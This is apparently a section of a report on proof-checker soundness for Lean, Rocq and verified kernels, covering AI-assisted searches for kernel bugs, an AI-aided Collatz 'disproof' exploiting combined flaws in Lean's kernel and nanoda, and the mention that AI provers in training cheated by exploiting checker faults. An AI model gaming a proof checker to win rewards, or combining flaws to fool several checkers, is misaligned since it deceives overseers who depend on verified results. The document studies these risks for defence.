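Finding a flaw depends much less on luck when an AI searches for one deliberately. Someone gives the AI the checker's source code, explains what a proof of False is, and asks for one. The AI can then look for a missing condition in the code, write a proof that depends on its absence, run the checker on the proof, and learn from the result.

In March 2026, Stérin used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to search for flaws in proof checkers. In about 72 hours, the search produced seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. It also produced two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, an independent Lean checker written in Lean.

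The successes are easy to trust because anyone can run the checker on the file and see whether it accepts a contradiction. This test doesn't depend on how the AI found the contradiction or whether its explanation makes sense. The successes show that an AI model available in early 2026, with some human help, could find serious bugs in a kernel that experts had worked on for decades.

The comparison between the systems is much less reliable, because experts gave the searches unequal hints. A hint can save an AI days of reading by pointing it to a fragile part of the kernel. Rocq also has a larger kernel than Lean and a detailed public list of past bugs, which an AI could use to guess where another might be. The searches produced seven proofs in Rocq and none in Lean, which could be because Lean's kernel is sounder or because the Rocq searches received better hints.

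The zero also does not mean that Lean's kernel had no bugs. If a search of this strength would find three bugs in a kernel on average, and each find is independent of the others, it would still find none about 5% of the time. The zero is therefore some evidence against a large number of easily found bugs, but not against a few that are hard to find.

In July, Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel, numbered #14484, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July (Lean, 2026). Later that month, the Collatz "disproof", which also involved AI assistance, relied on another kernel bug. Stérin's search had missed these bugs, unless Lean's developers introduced them after March.

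Bug #14484 could make the kernel accept a proof of False or of any other statement, but only if a malicious metaprogram (a program that Lean runs while it processes a file) was running in the same process as the kernel. According to the release notes, such a program already had blunter ways to get a bad proof accepted. The procedure that Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs was not vulnerable.

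That makes the bug less alarming for users who follow the recommendation. It still matters, because the DeepSeek and LongCat cases show that developers of AI provers have not always used the strictest check available. The discovery is also hard to interpret as evidence about AI. According to the notes, the model helped Hulin, but they don't record which of them suspected the fault, how many unsuccessful approaches they tried, or how long the discovery took.

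Daniel Selsam of OpenAI was involved in a later audit. An audit can be more informative than a search for a single contradiction if it goes through the code part by part and records which parts it covered. Readers can then see which parts the auditors searched hard without finding a flaw and which they never examined.

In the training cases, the AI cheated without being asked, but it used faults outside the kernel. The directed searches found kernel bugs after a person asked for them. Neither group of evidence shows a prover breaking a kernel unprompted during ordinary training. That looks more plausible as provers become better at reading code, because a model that can find a kernel bug on request could also do so unprompted if it had an incentive, and a reward for accepted proofs may provide one.

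### Whether defenders can find the bugs first

If an AI can find bugs for an attacker, it can also find them for the people who maintain the checker. They can run the same search before they release a new version, fix what it finds, and repeat. On this view, AI is good for soundness because tedious expert work now takes little effort.

The earlier formula gives a rough idea of how well this works. Suppose a kernel has one flaw. The defenders make N attempts to find it, and fix it if they succeed. An attacker then makes N attempts of the same quality. Let s be the chance that N attempts all miss. The attacker succeeds only if the defenders miss the flaw and the attacker finds it, which has probability s × (1 − s). This is at most 25%, however hard the flaw is to find, because the defenders have probably fixed an easy flaw and the attacker will probably miss a very hard one.

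The balance changes if one side searches more than the other:

| Defenders' attempts | Attacker's chance of success, at worst |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the attacker's | 72% |
| The same as the attacker's | 25% |
| Ten times the attacker's | 3.5% |

These figures are again illustrative and apply to a single flaw. With ten independent flaws, each at the worst level of difficulty, an attacker who searches as hard as the defenders would succeed about 94% of the time. Defenders therefore gain the most from searching first when the kernel has few flaws, which is another reason to keep kernels small.

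Defenders have some advantages. They can aim every attempt at the kernel, whereas a prover in training spends most of its attempts on mathematics. If a directed attempt is a million times more likely to hit a flaw than an ordinary proof is, then 10,000 directed attempts are about as likely to hit one as ten billion ordinary proofs. Repairs can also be fast. skybrian notes that Lean's developers pushed a fix for the Collatz bug an hour after they received the report. A fix protects everyone who installs it.

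Many people don't install the repaired version of a checker, at least not soon. DeepSeek evaluated its models on Lean 4.9.0, which had been out since the previous July, to keep the same testing environment as for its earlier prover. Newer versions of Lean no longer had the fault by the time Rute wrote his summary. If a user is running a checker with an old bug, an attacker doesn't need to find a new one and can use the public record of repaired bugs to find the old one.

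Defenders also have to search again whenever the kernel changes. The 25% estimate assumes that the kernel doesn't change after they finish. If a developer adds a faster arithmetic routine a week later, nobody has searched that code for flaws. Only people who use the exact version that the defenders examined get the full benefit of the search.

The assumption of equal quality may also fail. A company that trains a prover against a checker for months may produce an AI that is better at exploiting that checker's weaknesses than any general model the checker's maintainers can rent. The company is then best placed to look for flaws, but only if it treats a sudden improvement as a possible fault rather than a success to announce. Meituan's researchers did this when the pass rate jumped.

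In the discussion that Rute started, GasStationManager recommended that companies build the safest available proof check into training from the beginning, even though it would be slower. Repairing the reward later wastes the computing power already used, and the model may keep some of its bad habits, as the 203 rejected proofs from LongCat's retrained model suggest. A strict check removes the crude exploits, which are the ones developers notice, but leaves any that are subtle enough to pass.

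Defenders can repair only the flaws they learn about. The Collatz "disproof" attracted attention because the problem is famous. The DeepSeek proofs were for competition problems that do have solutions, so the statements looked fine, and people noticed the fault only because they read the proofs. A prover that uses an exploit on true but difficult theorems will look more capable, and few people will read a proof that runs to millions of lines.

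## Checking with several independent checkers

Anyone who doubts Lean's kernel can have a different program check the same proof. Lean can export a proof object to a text file, along with every definition and lemma it depends on, and any program that implements Lean's rules can check that file. The best-known of these checkers is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. A user who accepts only theorems that pass both Lean's kernel and nanoda is safe from a bug that affects just one of them.

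In slides published in June, Lean (2026) lists four kernels written in three programming languages and points out that disagreements between two independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. A second checker can therefore stop a bad proof and alert developers to the bug that let it pass the first. How often it does either depends on how often both checkers wrongly accept the same proofs.

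### Multiplying failure rates

Suppose checkers A and B each wrongly accept one in a thousand of the invalid proofs people submit. If their failures are independent, both accept a given invalid proof with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

If the checkers' failures are related, the chance that both fail is A's failure rate multiplied by the chance that B fails on a proof that A has wrongly accepted. If A's failure rate is 0.001 and B fails on a tenth of those proofs, the chance that both fail is 0.001 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand. Adding B then reduces the risk by a factor of ten, instead of the factor of a thousand expected if the failures were independent.

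Checkers written by different programmers can have related failures even if they share no code. Suppose that 1% of invalid proofs involve a difficult feature of the logic, and that each checker wrongly accepts 10% of those and makes no other mistakes. Each checker then fails on 0.1% of invalid proofs, as before. Both fail on 1% × 10% × 10%, which is again one in ten thousand, even though their failures on the difficult proofs are independent. A third checker of the same kind would reduce this to one in a hundred thousand, compared with one in a billion if all failures were independent.

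### How a prover can combine two flaws

These figures apply to people who write invalid proofs by accident. An adversarial prover can look for a flaw in each checker separately and then write one proof that exploits both flaws.

Take two toy checkers that can do arithmetic. Checker A has a bug that makes it calculate 7 × 8 as 54, and checker B has one that makes it calculate 3 + 4 as 8. A proof that relies on the first mistake gets past A, but B rejects it, and the reverse holds for the second mistake. But the prover can define a test that returns true if either 7 × 8 = 54 or 3 + 4 = 8:

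| | Checker A's result | Checker B's result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 = 54 | true | false | false |
| 3 + 4 = 8 | false | true | false |
| Either one | true | true | false |

Both checkers calculate that the test returns true. The prover can also prove that it returns false, using general laws of arithmetic that don't trigger either bug. Both checkers therefore accept a contradiction, although no single bug affects both.

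Searching for the flaws separately takes far fewer attempts than multiplying the odds suggests. Suppose one attempt in a million finds a usable flaw in checker A, and the same is true of checker B. A prover that relied on a random proof getting past both would need about a trillion attempts, or roughly 32,000 years at one attempt per second. A prover that searched for the two flaws separately would need about two million attempts, or 23 days, plus the time to combine them. Each further checker adds another million attempts instead of multiplying the total by a million. Some pairs of flaws may be hard to combine, so the actual number of attempts will be somewhat higher than the sum.

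Using several checkers helps the user because the prover needs a flaw in every one, so a single sound checker is enough to stop it. If the prover has a 50% chance of finding a usable flaw in any given checker, and the checkers' flaws are unrelated, its chance of finding one in each of ten checkers is about one in a thousand. The 50% is the chance that a usable flaw exists and the prover finds it, not the chance that a random proof triggers one. The calculation fails if all ten checkers have the same weakness.

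Using several checkers also makes it harder for a prover to learn an exploit during training. If the developer rewards only proofs that pass every checker, a proof that gets past just one gets no reward, so training doesn't make that exploit more common. The prover would have to happen to exploit a flaw in every checker in the same proof. This works only while the prover can't find out which checker rejected its proof. If it can run the checkers itself, it can search for one flaw at a time.

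### Cases where a second checker helped

In 2022, a bug in the arithmetic of Lean's kernel made it accept an invalid proof, which nanoda, a second checker, rejected. A second checker is well suited to catching arithmetic bugs because it would accept the same wrong calculation only if it had a bug that gave the same wrong answer, which is unlikely unless the two programs share code. But nobody had designed the proof to get past nanoda, so this is evidence about accidental failures, not about a prover that attacks both checkers.

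Stérin's AI-assisted search found three proofs of False in nanoda and lean4lean but none in the official kernel. Anyone who also required the official kernel to accept a proof would therefore have rejected all three.

Independent checkers can also protect users from bugs in the official kernel. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel and related code in the release of 10 August. Two of them fix soundness bugs that also affected users of Comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs. According to the notes, these users were protected if they also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

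Disagreements between checkers have exposed smaller faults too. In January 2026, Breitner opened a discussion of a new website that runs many Lean checkers on the same collection of proofs (*Lean Kernel Arena*, 2026). In the first results, nanoda accepted a "theorem" whose statement wasn't a proposition, while the official kernel rejected it. Breitner considered this borderline, because nobody could use it to prove False. Bailey added the missing check within half an hour. By late February, writing tests for the site had uncovered problems in both nanoda and lean4lean.

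A disagreement between checkers doesn't always mean that one is unsound. The Lean Kernel Arena includes 30 corner cases for which it accepts either answer. lean4lean rejects seven of the 150 valid test proofs, including a 1.5 GB file called navier-stokes-euler. A user who requires many checkers to agree will have to investigate some false alarms.

Computing time is a much smaller problem. By the site's measurements, nanoda takes 16 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, and the official kernel takes 33.7. Bailey thinks nanoda is faster because it does only one job and can manage memory more simply. Even checking the whole library with all fifteen checkers that reject every invalid test would take less than five hours.

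### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have tried to settle the conjecture for almost a century.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof, which an AI had helped him produce, contained no placeholders. Paulson noted on his blog Machine Logic that both Lean and nanoda had accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported the kernel bug as #14576.

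De Moura then published a postmortem, which skybrian excerpted. It traces the bug to the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. Suppose that `Labelled n A` is a type whose values each store something of type A. The label `n` is a parameter of the type, but none of the stored data mentions it. Such an unused parameter is called a phantom parameter. The bug works like this:

1. A user defines a new type T, whose values can contain a `Labelled n T`.
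2. The kernel builds an auxiliary type, which is a copy of `Labelled` with `n` and T filled in.
3. Because the stored data doesn't mention `n`, the label doesn't appear anywhere in the copy.
4. The kernel checks the copy and accepts T, but it never checks `n`.

The user can therefore replace `n` with an expression that has no valid type, and the kernel will accept the definition containing it. According to the postmortem, this was enough to make the kernel accept a proof of False, and the bug was a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

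nanoda did check the label, but it had a separate flaw in how it handled projections. A projection includes the name of the record's type, and nanoda didn't verify that name. The proof therefore used a label that was invalid but that nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's flaw, and the fix was about four days old when Kumar published his proof. The version of nanoda that accepted the proof was a week old.

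lean4lean had the kernel's bug too, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that the program probably shares some of the official kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". For each checker, the outcome depended on what it did with the label:

| Checker | What it did with the invalid label |
|---|---|
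| Official kernel | Never checked it |
| lean4lean | Never checked it, for the same reason |
| nanoda, before its fix | Checked it and wrongly accepted it |
| nanoda, after its fix | Checks it and rejects it |

The two flaws were easier to combine than the toy checkers' flaws. The official kernel ignored the label, so the prover could put anything there that got past nanoda, and getting past lean4lean took no extra work.

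Lean's developers fixed the kernel on 28 July, the day of Gopinathan's report, and released the patched version the same day (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026). The release notes warn that the bug could be exploited even against users of Comparator, and they recommend updating nanoda as well. They also say that the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, will invest in more independent checkers and more testing. The August release added further checks to the kernel, including one on the type name in a projection, which nanoda had failed to verify.

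Ordinary Lean source code could not have triggered the kernel bug, because the elaborator checks the label and would have reported an error. The proof avoided this check by using a metaprogram to send the definition straight to the kernel. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post signed by Max and Thomas, suggests using the elaborator's check as a defence. A program could turn every definition in a suspicious proof back into source code, run the elaborator on it again, and flag the ones that fail. The elaborator can reject valid definitions, but it would have exposed an error that two kernels missed.

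According to the post, Kumar used the bug "cheekily" to launch a company whose product relies on Candle, a verified checker he co-wrote. Reviewers, including the AI model Claude, could tell that the proof was cheating. The case shows that a person working with an AI in 2026 could combine flaws in two separately written checkers into one proof, though the AI didn't do this on its own initiative during training.

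### Whether the timing was a coincidence

Kumar's proof relied on a nanoda flaw that someone else had reported only days earlier. He believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI had seen the report. Breitner suggested that both discoveries came at about the same time because AI models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

Breitner's explanation fits the other events of that week. Three days before Kumar published his proof, Lean released the fix for the kernel bug that Hulin found with an AI model's help. Two people who search the same program with similar models will also tend to find the same flaws, because both will find the easy ones first. *Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports that AI adversarial testing had found three more soundness issues in the kernel by mid-September. These later finds support Breitner's explanation less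 than they seem to, because the Collatz case gave people a good reason to search harder.

The attack was easier if the AI had read the public report of the nanoda flaw, because it then had to find only one new flaw. Otherwise, the AI (or Kumar) found two. Records of the AI's work might settle the question by showing whether it used the nanoda flaw before Chen reported it. Either way, a user with an old version of nanoda was exposed.

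### Failures that checkers share

Few systems have enough independent checkers to measure how often their failures overlap. Lean now does. On 28 November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers and 97 invalid test proofs that a sound checker should reject. Twenty-seven of the checkers accepted none of the invalid proofs. Fifteen of these rejected all 97, while the other twelve declined some tests, crashed or ran out of time. The remaining nine wrongly accepted at least one:

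| Checker | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|
| tenet-jvm | 1 |
| nanoclo | 2 |
| vow-lean-kernel | 2 |
| canonical-min | 2 |
| lazylean | 3 |
| rpylean | 4 |
| metalean-slow | 4 |
| metalean-fast | 5 |
| nanoclo-fortran | 6 |

In total, there were 29 wrong acceptances, involving only 14 of the 97 tests. Six checkers (nanoclo, nanoclo-fortran, vow-lean-kernel, lazylean and the two metalean checkers) accepted the same invalid proof, `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`.

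Some of this overlap comes from shared code. The two metalean checkers come from the same version of the same source code, so they count as one program here. Judging by their names, nanoclo and nanoclo-fortran are probably related, and nanoclo-fortran accepts both of the invalid proofs that nanoclo accepts. If each pair counts as one program, the number that accepted `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested` falls from six to four.

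Even after the pairs are merged, programs with no obvious connection fail on the same proofs more often than independent programs would. Merging leaves seven programs with 23 wrong acceptances in total, and seven of the 97 tests were wrongly accepted by at least two programs. If each program's failures had fallen on the tests at random, only about two tests would have been wrongly accepted by at least two programs.

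Nested types explain much of this. Five of the 14 tests have "nested" in their names, and they account for 16 of the 29 wrong acceptances. The official kernel's July bug was also in its handling of nested types. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, calls inductive types a vulnerable spot in Lean and says that researchers are still working on the theory behind them. As in the earlier example, where 1% of proofs were difficult for both checkers, programmers working independently can make mistakes in the same place because that part of the logic is hard to get right.

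These figures have two weaknesses as an estimate of how often good checkers fail together. The tests aren't a random sample of invalid proofs, because people write them to target difficult features and known mistakes. And some of the nine checkers that failed were unfinished, as Julian Berman's rpylean still was in February. Mature checkers may fail together less often, or just as often but on flaws that no test covers yet.

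The number of checkers on the site also overstates how many independent programs there are. The fifteen with perfect scores include two versions of the official kernel, as well as lean4lean, which derives from it. kefir and pestka each appear twice, once in a WebAssembly version that can run in web browsers. That leaves at most eleven separate programs. There could be fewer, since a programmer can copy an idea from another checker without copying its code. If several developers have the same AI model write their checkers, the model's habitual mistakes could end up in all of them.

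Checkers can also share mistakes because there is no complete written specification of what a Lean checker should accept. Breitner said in January that developers had little to go on except the official kernel's behaviour. Bailey changed nanoda to match it, which was reasonable in that case because the official kernel was stricter. But developers who copy the official kernel's behaviour will also copy any mistakes in it. The site could make this more common by rewarding agreement with the expected answers, although anyone can ask for an answer to be changed.

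### What a perfect score leaves out

The official kernel now rejects all 97 invalid proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* shows that these include `nested-unused-param`, which, judging by its name, tests for the July bug. Someone had to know about the bug before they could write a test to catch it.

In February, Breitner reported that the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean could each pass every test on the site, though not all in the same run. The July bug was probably in the official kernel at the time, and nanoda may already have had its projection flaw. No test covered either flaw, so a checker could get a perfect score despite having one.

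The 97 tests aren't a random sample of all invalid proofs, and an adversarial prover will choose a proof unlike any of them. The collection is public, so the prover can even run the tests first to see which mistakes the checkers already avoid. If the sample were random, rejecting all 97 would show with 95% confidence that the checker wrongly accepts at most about 3% of invalid proofs, which would still be a poor guarantee against a prover that makes millions of attempts.

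The tests still show whether a new checker, or a faster version of an existing one, repeats a known error. Breitner has encouraged people to look for new errors by offering a drink to anyone who finds a hole in mini, a small checker he wrote, since each hole means that a test is missing. The tests don't cover a flaw that several checkers share until someone finds it in one of them.

### Whether beating every kernel is fundamentally harder

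Beating every kernel at once can't be easier than beating one, because a proof that gets past all of them also gets past each one. In March 2026, de Moura argued that it is fundamentally harder. Four months later, Kumar's proof got past the official kernel and a slightly old version of nanoda, and the extra work was finding one more flaw or reading about it. If "fundamentally harder" means that each additional kernel multiplies the prover's work, the claim is wrong whenever every kernel has a flaw that the prover can find and combine with the others.

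The claim is much stronger if at least some of the kernels are sound, because the prover then can't succeed unless it attacks something outside the kernels. A good reason to use more than two kernels is that each extra one makes it more likely that at least one is sound, and nobody needs to know which. Thomas mentions the hope that there will be so many different kernels that no AI can get past them all, but he says he isn't counting on preventive measures like this. He has bet Max $256 that, within a year, no misleading AI proof of a significant result will pass Comparator and then survive 48 hours of expert attention. His main reason is that Lean gives people many ways to inspect a suspicious proof after it has passed.

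More kernels don't help with mistakes in anything they all depend on, including the rules of the logic and the exported file they read. If the export program left out a condition from a theorem, all the kernels could correctly approve the wrong statement. People can't easily check the file by eye. In the discussion that Breitner started, James Hanson reported that the export of a basic fact about addition, n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1, was 572 lines long.

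Users also have to keep each kernel up to date. In July, even those who ran two kernels needed the latest version of nanoda, and each additional kernel is another project to follow. An out-of-date kernel does no harm as an additional check, since it can only reject proofs that the others accept, but it may add very little protection if its flaws are public.

Kernels that work in different ways should therefore be more valuable than a larger number of similar ones. One approach is to translate Lean's inductive types into simpler constructions and then check the result with a kernel for a simpler theory. Breitner's project lean-inductive-models is a step toward this. The simpler kernel would not need special code for nested types, where Lean checkers most often fail together. As with the types that Isabelle/HOL constructs outside its kernel, a mistake in the translation would normally just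 make the check fail, provided that something also confirms that the translated theorem means the same as the original.

For someone checking an AI's proof today, running a current version of nanoda alongside the official kernel is clearly worthwhile, since it takes minutes and would have caught several recent bugs. A third checker should come from a different code lineage. That makes lean4lean a poor choice, though it has a separate advantage, since Carneiro has partly proved that it follows the rules of Lean's logic.

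## Checkers that have been proved correct

A verified checker comes with a formal proof that its code is correct, so in principle a user could run it alone instead of running several checkers and hoping that at least one is sound. In practice, most of these proofs leave out something a user would want covered.

### What a correctness proof covers

The ten-line checker for the logic of → is simple enough to verify by hand. Let every letter be either true or false, and let A → B be false only when A is true and B is false. Call a formula valid if it is true for every choice of values. The checker accepts only valid formulas:

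1. The first axiom pattern, A → (B → A), is valid. It could be false only if A were true and B → A were false, but B → A is true whenever A is.
2. The second pattern is valid too. It could be false only if A → (B → C), A → B and A were all true and C were false. But then B would be true, and therefore C as well.
3. If A and A → B are valid, so is B, because B has to be true whenever both of them are.
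4. The checker accepts a line only if it fits a pattern or follows by modus ponens from earlier lines. Every line of an accepted proof is therefore valid, including the last one, which is the goal.

The letter P by itself isn't valid, because P can be false, so the checker will never accept it.

The same argument fails for the damaged checker, which doesn't test whether the premise matches the implication. Step 4 no longer holds because the checker can accept a line that doesn't follow by modus ponens. A developer who tried to write the proof would get stuck at the step that relies on the missing test, even though the damaged checker accepts every valid proof.

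For a real checker, a full proof has to establish three claims:

- The logic is sound. Everything its rules derive is true in some model, a mathematical structure that gives the statements a meaning. In the toy logic, the true and false values do this.
- The algorithm follows the logic. Whenever it accepts a proof of a statement, the rules derive that statement.
- The running code follows the algorithm. Whenever the machine reports success, the algorithm would have accepted the same statement and proof.

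Each claim rules out a different kind of bug. Isabelle's circular definitions were a flaw in the logic's rules, a forgotten condition on substitution is a flaw in the algorithm, and a compiler bug affects only the running code. When Carneiro announced lean4lean in 2023, he said he was more worried that Lean's kernel might not follow its theory than that the theory might be unsound: "In a big program there is a lot of room for trivial errors".

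None of the three claims requires the checker to accept any proofs. A program that rejects every proof is sound, so a soundness proof doesn't show that a checker is useful.

### Why the proofs need assumptions

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what anyone can prove about the soundness of a logic. A consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms.

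If Lean could prove, from its usual axioms, that everything its logic derives is true, it could also prove that its logic never derives False, which means that the logic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean could prove this only if its logic were inconsistent, and then the proof would be worthless.

Proving a logic like Lean's sound therefore requires assuming something stronger. Carneiro's proof on paper interprets Lean's types as sets and assumes that there are inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that standard set theory can't prove they exist. A Lean proof uses only finitely many universes, so a proof of False in Lean would turn into a contradiction in set theory with some particular finite number of inaccessibles. Lean can prove that set theory with any particular finite number of inaccessibles is consistent, but it can't prove this for all finite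 numbers at once, because its own consistency would follow.

A soundness proof that assumes more than the logic does can still expose a design mistake, though someone who doubts the logic won't be persuaded by it. If the designers add a rule that conflicts with the others, then even if the proof assumes many large cardinals, it will fail at that rule.

Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a checker's algorithm follows the rules of its logic. The proof only has to show that a program matches a list of rules, so it can succeed even if nobody knows whether the rules are consistent. The theorem also doesn't apply to logics too weak to express arithmetic. The toy checker's proof needed no special assumptions because it concerns such a logic, one that deals only with true and false values.

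### Proofs that reach the machine code

John Harrison, the creator of HOL Light, found two ways to work within Gödel's limit in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006). The first was to remove the axiom that an infinite set exists. Ordinary HOL Light can prove the remaining logic consistent, because finite sets are enough to interpret it. The second was to keep the axiom and prove the full logic consistent in HOL Light with one extra axiom, which supplies a much larger universe of sets. Harrison also verified a detailed model of the kernel, but the model left out the rules for definitions, and no formal proof connected it to the OCaml code that people run.

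Later projects closed both gaps. Ramana Kumar and colleagues added definitions, using HOL4, another proof assistant for higher-order logic. In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented Candle, a clone of HOL Light with a proof that extends to the machine code. The proof has several stages:

1. The developers define the kernel's functions in HOL4 and prove that they follow the rules of higher-order logic, which they also prove sound. This assumes a large enough universe of sets.
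2. A tool translates the functions into CakeML, a version of the programming language ML, and proves that each translation computes the same function.
3. CakeML's compiler turns the program into machine code. Its developers have proved that the machine code behaves like the source program.

Candle's correctness proof also covers programs that its users write, including scripts from an AI. It shows that every theorem Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic, whatever programs users run. Bauer's defence of running users' programs in the kernel would require a theorem of this kind.

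Milawa, the prover with a replaceable proof checker, was verified down to machine code earlier. Jared Davis built it for his 2009 doctoral thesis. In 2014, Myreen and Davis proved in HOL4 that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel follows the logic, including when it replaces a checker. They combined this with an earlier proof about the Lisp runtime that executes the kernel to show that the machine code prints only true theorems. HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's, so the proof needed no extra axiom about sets.

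The same approach works well for the certificates that SAT solvers write. In 2021, Yong Kiam Tan, Marijn Heule and Myreen published cake_lpr, which checks certificates that a formula can't be made true. They verified it in HOL4 and compiled it with CakeML. Their theorem is that if the machine code accepts a certificate, the formula in the input file can't be made true. The theorem also covers how the checker reads that file. As with the toy checker, the proof doesn't require assuming that large infinite sets exist.

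### Rocq, Isabelle and Metamath Zero

A kernel for dependent type theory is much harder to verify than one for higher-order logic, because it has to check whether two terms compute to the same thing. MetaRocq (formerly MetaCoq) is Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues' project to verify a type checker for Rocq in Rocq itself. Rocq requires functions to terminate, so they had to show that their checker always finishes. To do this, they assumed as an axiom that every well-typed term in Rocq's logic eventually finishes computing.

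This assumption implies that the logic is consistent. A proof of False that used no axioms would have to finish computing and produce a value of the type False, but False has no values. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem therefore rules out a proof of the assumption in Rocq, if Rocq is consistent. Without the assumption, MetaRocq doesn't establish that Rocq's logic is sound.

The researchers also assume that Rocq's guard checker works correctly, which is a large assumption given its record of soundness bugs. They did, however, prove that their checker is complete, so it accepts every valid input for the logic they formalised. Carneiro notes that Lean can't have a complete checker, because some of the checks its kernel has to perform are undecidable.

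In 2021, Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf formalised Isabelle's basic logic in Isabelle/HOL and verified a program that checks Isabelle's proof objects. They proved that the conclusion of any proof the checker accepts follows from the given axioms, but not that those axioms are consistent. They described the checker as inefficient, though they ran it on proofs from several of Isabelle's logics.

Carneiro designed Metamath Zero with verification in mind, giving it a very simple logic and a proof format that a program can check quickly. In his 2020 paper, he reported that it checked the main Metamath library in under 200 milliseconds. He planned to verify the checker down to its machine code and then use it to check other proof systems, but in that paper the verification was still a goal.

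### How much of Lean4Lean is proved

Lean4Lean is both a verification project and a checker that people can use now. Carneiro first built a checker for all of Lean's logic and then set out to prove it correct, whereas MetaRocq's developers proved more about a checker that supports fewer features.

Proving a checker correct is slow because real code differs from the rules on paper. The rule for giving a function a type takes one line, but Lean's kernel applies it to a whole series of nested functions at once. The kernel also delays replacing their variables, because doing so at every step would take time proportional to the square of the number of functions. Carneiro had to state precisely how the partly processed function relates to the original, then prove that each step preserves this relation.

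Some computations in Lean's logic never finish, so an assumption like MetaRocq's would be false. His checker instead allows at most 1,000 nested calls of certain kinds and reports an error if it reaches that limit. Lean can then prove, without an assumption about the logic, that the checker stops. The limit can make the checker reject a valid proof, but 1,000 was enough for all of Mathlib when he tested it.

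The published version of Carneiro's paper reports that he has verified the main body of the type checker. That includes the functions that assign types, simplify terms and compare them. Four parts remain unfinished:

- everything to do with inductive types and projections;
- some basic properties of Lean's typing rules, including that any two types of the same term are equal;
- a new method for comparing universe levels;
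- the function that adds new definitions and theorems to the kernel's table.

Carneiro considers the last gap the most significant, because nobody can use the kernel without that function. The existing proof covers checking a term against a table that is already correct. It doesn't yet establish that every new theorem lean4lean accepts follows from Lean's rules.

The bug behind the Collatz "disproof", which lean4lean shared with the official kernel, was in the handling of inductive types. That is one of the parts of lean4lean that the correctness proof doesn't cover, so the bug doesn't contradict the proof. But users most need the proof to cover inductive types, because that is where Lean checkers most often fail together.

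Carneiro's 2019 thesis gave a proof that any two types of the same term are equal, but he later found a mistake in a technical lemma. He still believes that the property holds, and he says that the soundness of the logic doesn't depend on it. Verifying the checker does require it in some form.

The soundness of Lean's logic has been proved only on paper. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), the abstract of a talk given in January, states that nobody had formalised the soundness proof. Carneiro's proof also predates Lean 4's changes to the theory.

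| Checker | Proof written in | Is the logic sound? | Does the algorithm follow the logic? | Does the machine code follow the algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison's model of HOL Light | HOL Light | Proved with an extra axiom | Proved without definitions | Not proved |
| Milawa | HOL4 | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Candle | HOL4 | Proved, assuming enough sets | Proved | Proved |
| cake_lpr | HOL4 | Proved | Proved | Proved |
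| MetaRocq | Rocq | Depends on assumed termination | Proved for most features | Partly proved |
| Isabelle proof checker | Isabelle/HOL | Not proved | Proved | Not proved |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | Proved on paper for Lean 3 | Partly proved | Not proved |

MetaRocq's entry in the last column refers to a proof about erasure, the step that removes proofs and types from a Rocq program before it runs. An ordinary OCaml compiler does much of the remaining compilation.

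### Bugs that the proofs exposed

An unfinished verification can still expose bugs. While working on Lean4Lean, Carneiro tried to prove that a minor simplification in the kernel never changes what a term means. The proof depended on a function that reports whether an expression refers to variables from outside it. He couldn't prove that the function was correct, and when he looked into why, he found a soundness bug in Lean:

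1. For speed, Lean stores a number with every expression that shows how far its references to outside variables reach. Zero means that there are none. The number has only 20 bits, so it can't exceed 1,048,575.
2. If the number would be too large, the program reports an error. But the error function didn't stop the program. It printed a message and returned a default value, which was zero.
3. The kernel then treated an expression full of outside variables as if it had none, and skipped work that it needed to do.

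The kernel's handling of universe levels had a similar fault. A user could hide a universe variable from the kernel by nesting an operation that has no effect, to a depth of about 16.8 million. The kernel would then treat the expression as having the same value whatever the variable stood for, which let the user prove that universe 0 equals universe 1. Nobody would write such an expression by accident, and ordinary tests don't include one.

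The developers fixed the bug by making the program crash when the number is too large. This protects users, but Lean's logic cannot represent a crash, so in the logic the function still returns a 20-bit number for every expression, even when the correct answer is larger. Carneiro's proof needs the function to be correct for all expressions, and he currently assumes that it is, although this can be disproved in Lean. Anything can be proved from a false assumption, so readers have to check that the proof uses this one only for expressions that a running program can handle.

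Carneiro also found that the official kernel, which does basic arithmetic with fast built-in code, didn't check that the definitions in its table, such as that of addition, match that code. He calls this technically unsound, though exploiting it would require replacing Lean's own basic library, which Lean doesn't support. lean4lean does make the check, which is safer when an untrusted prover supplies a complete file of definitions.

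MetaRocq exposed a bug in Rocq in a similar way. The researchers were trying to show that removing unused variables from the context doesn't affect whether two terms are equal. Rocq's implementation violated this property, even though it sounds too obvious to need a proof.

### Whether any checker in the Lean Kernel Arena is fully verified

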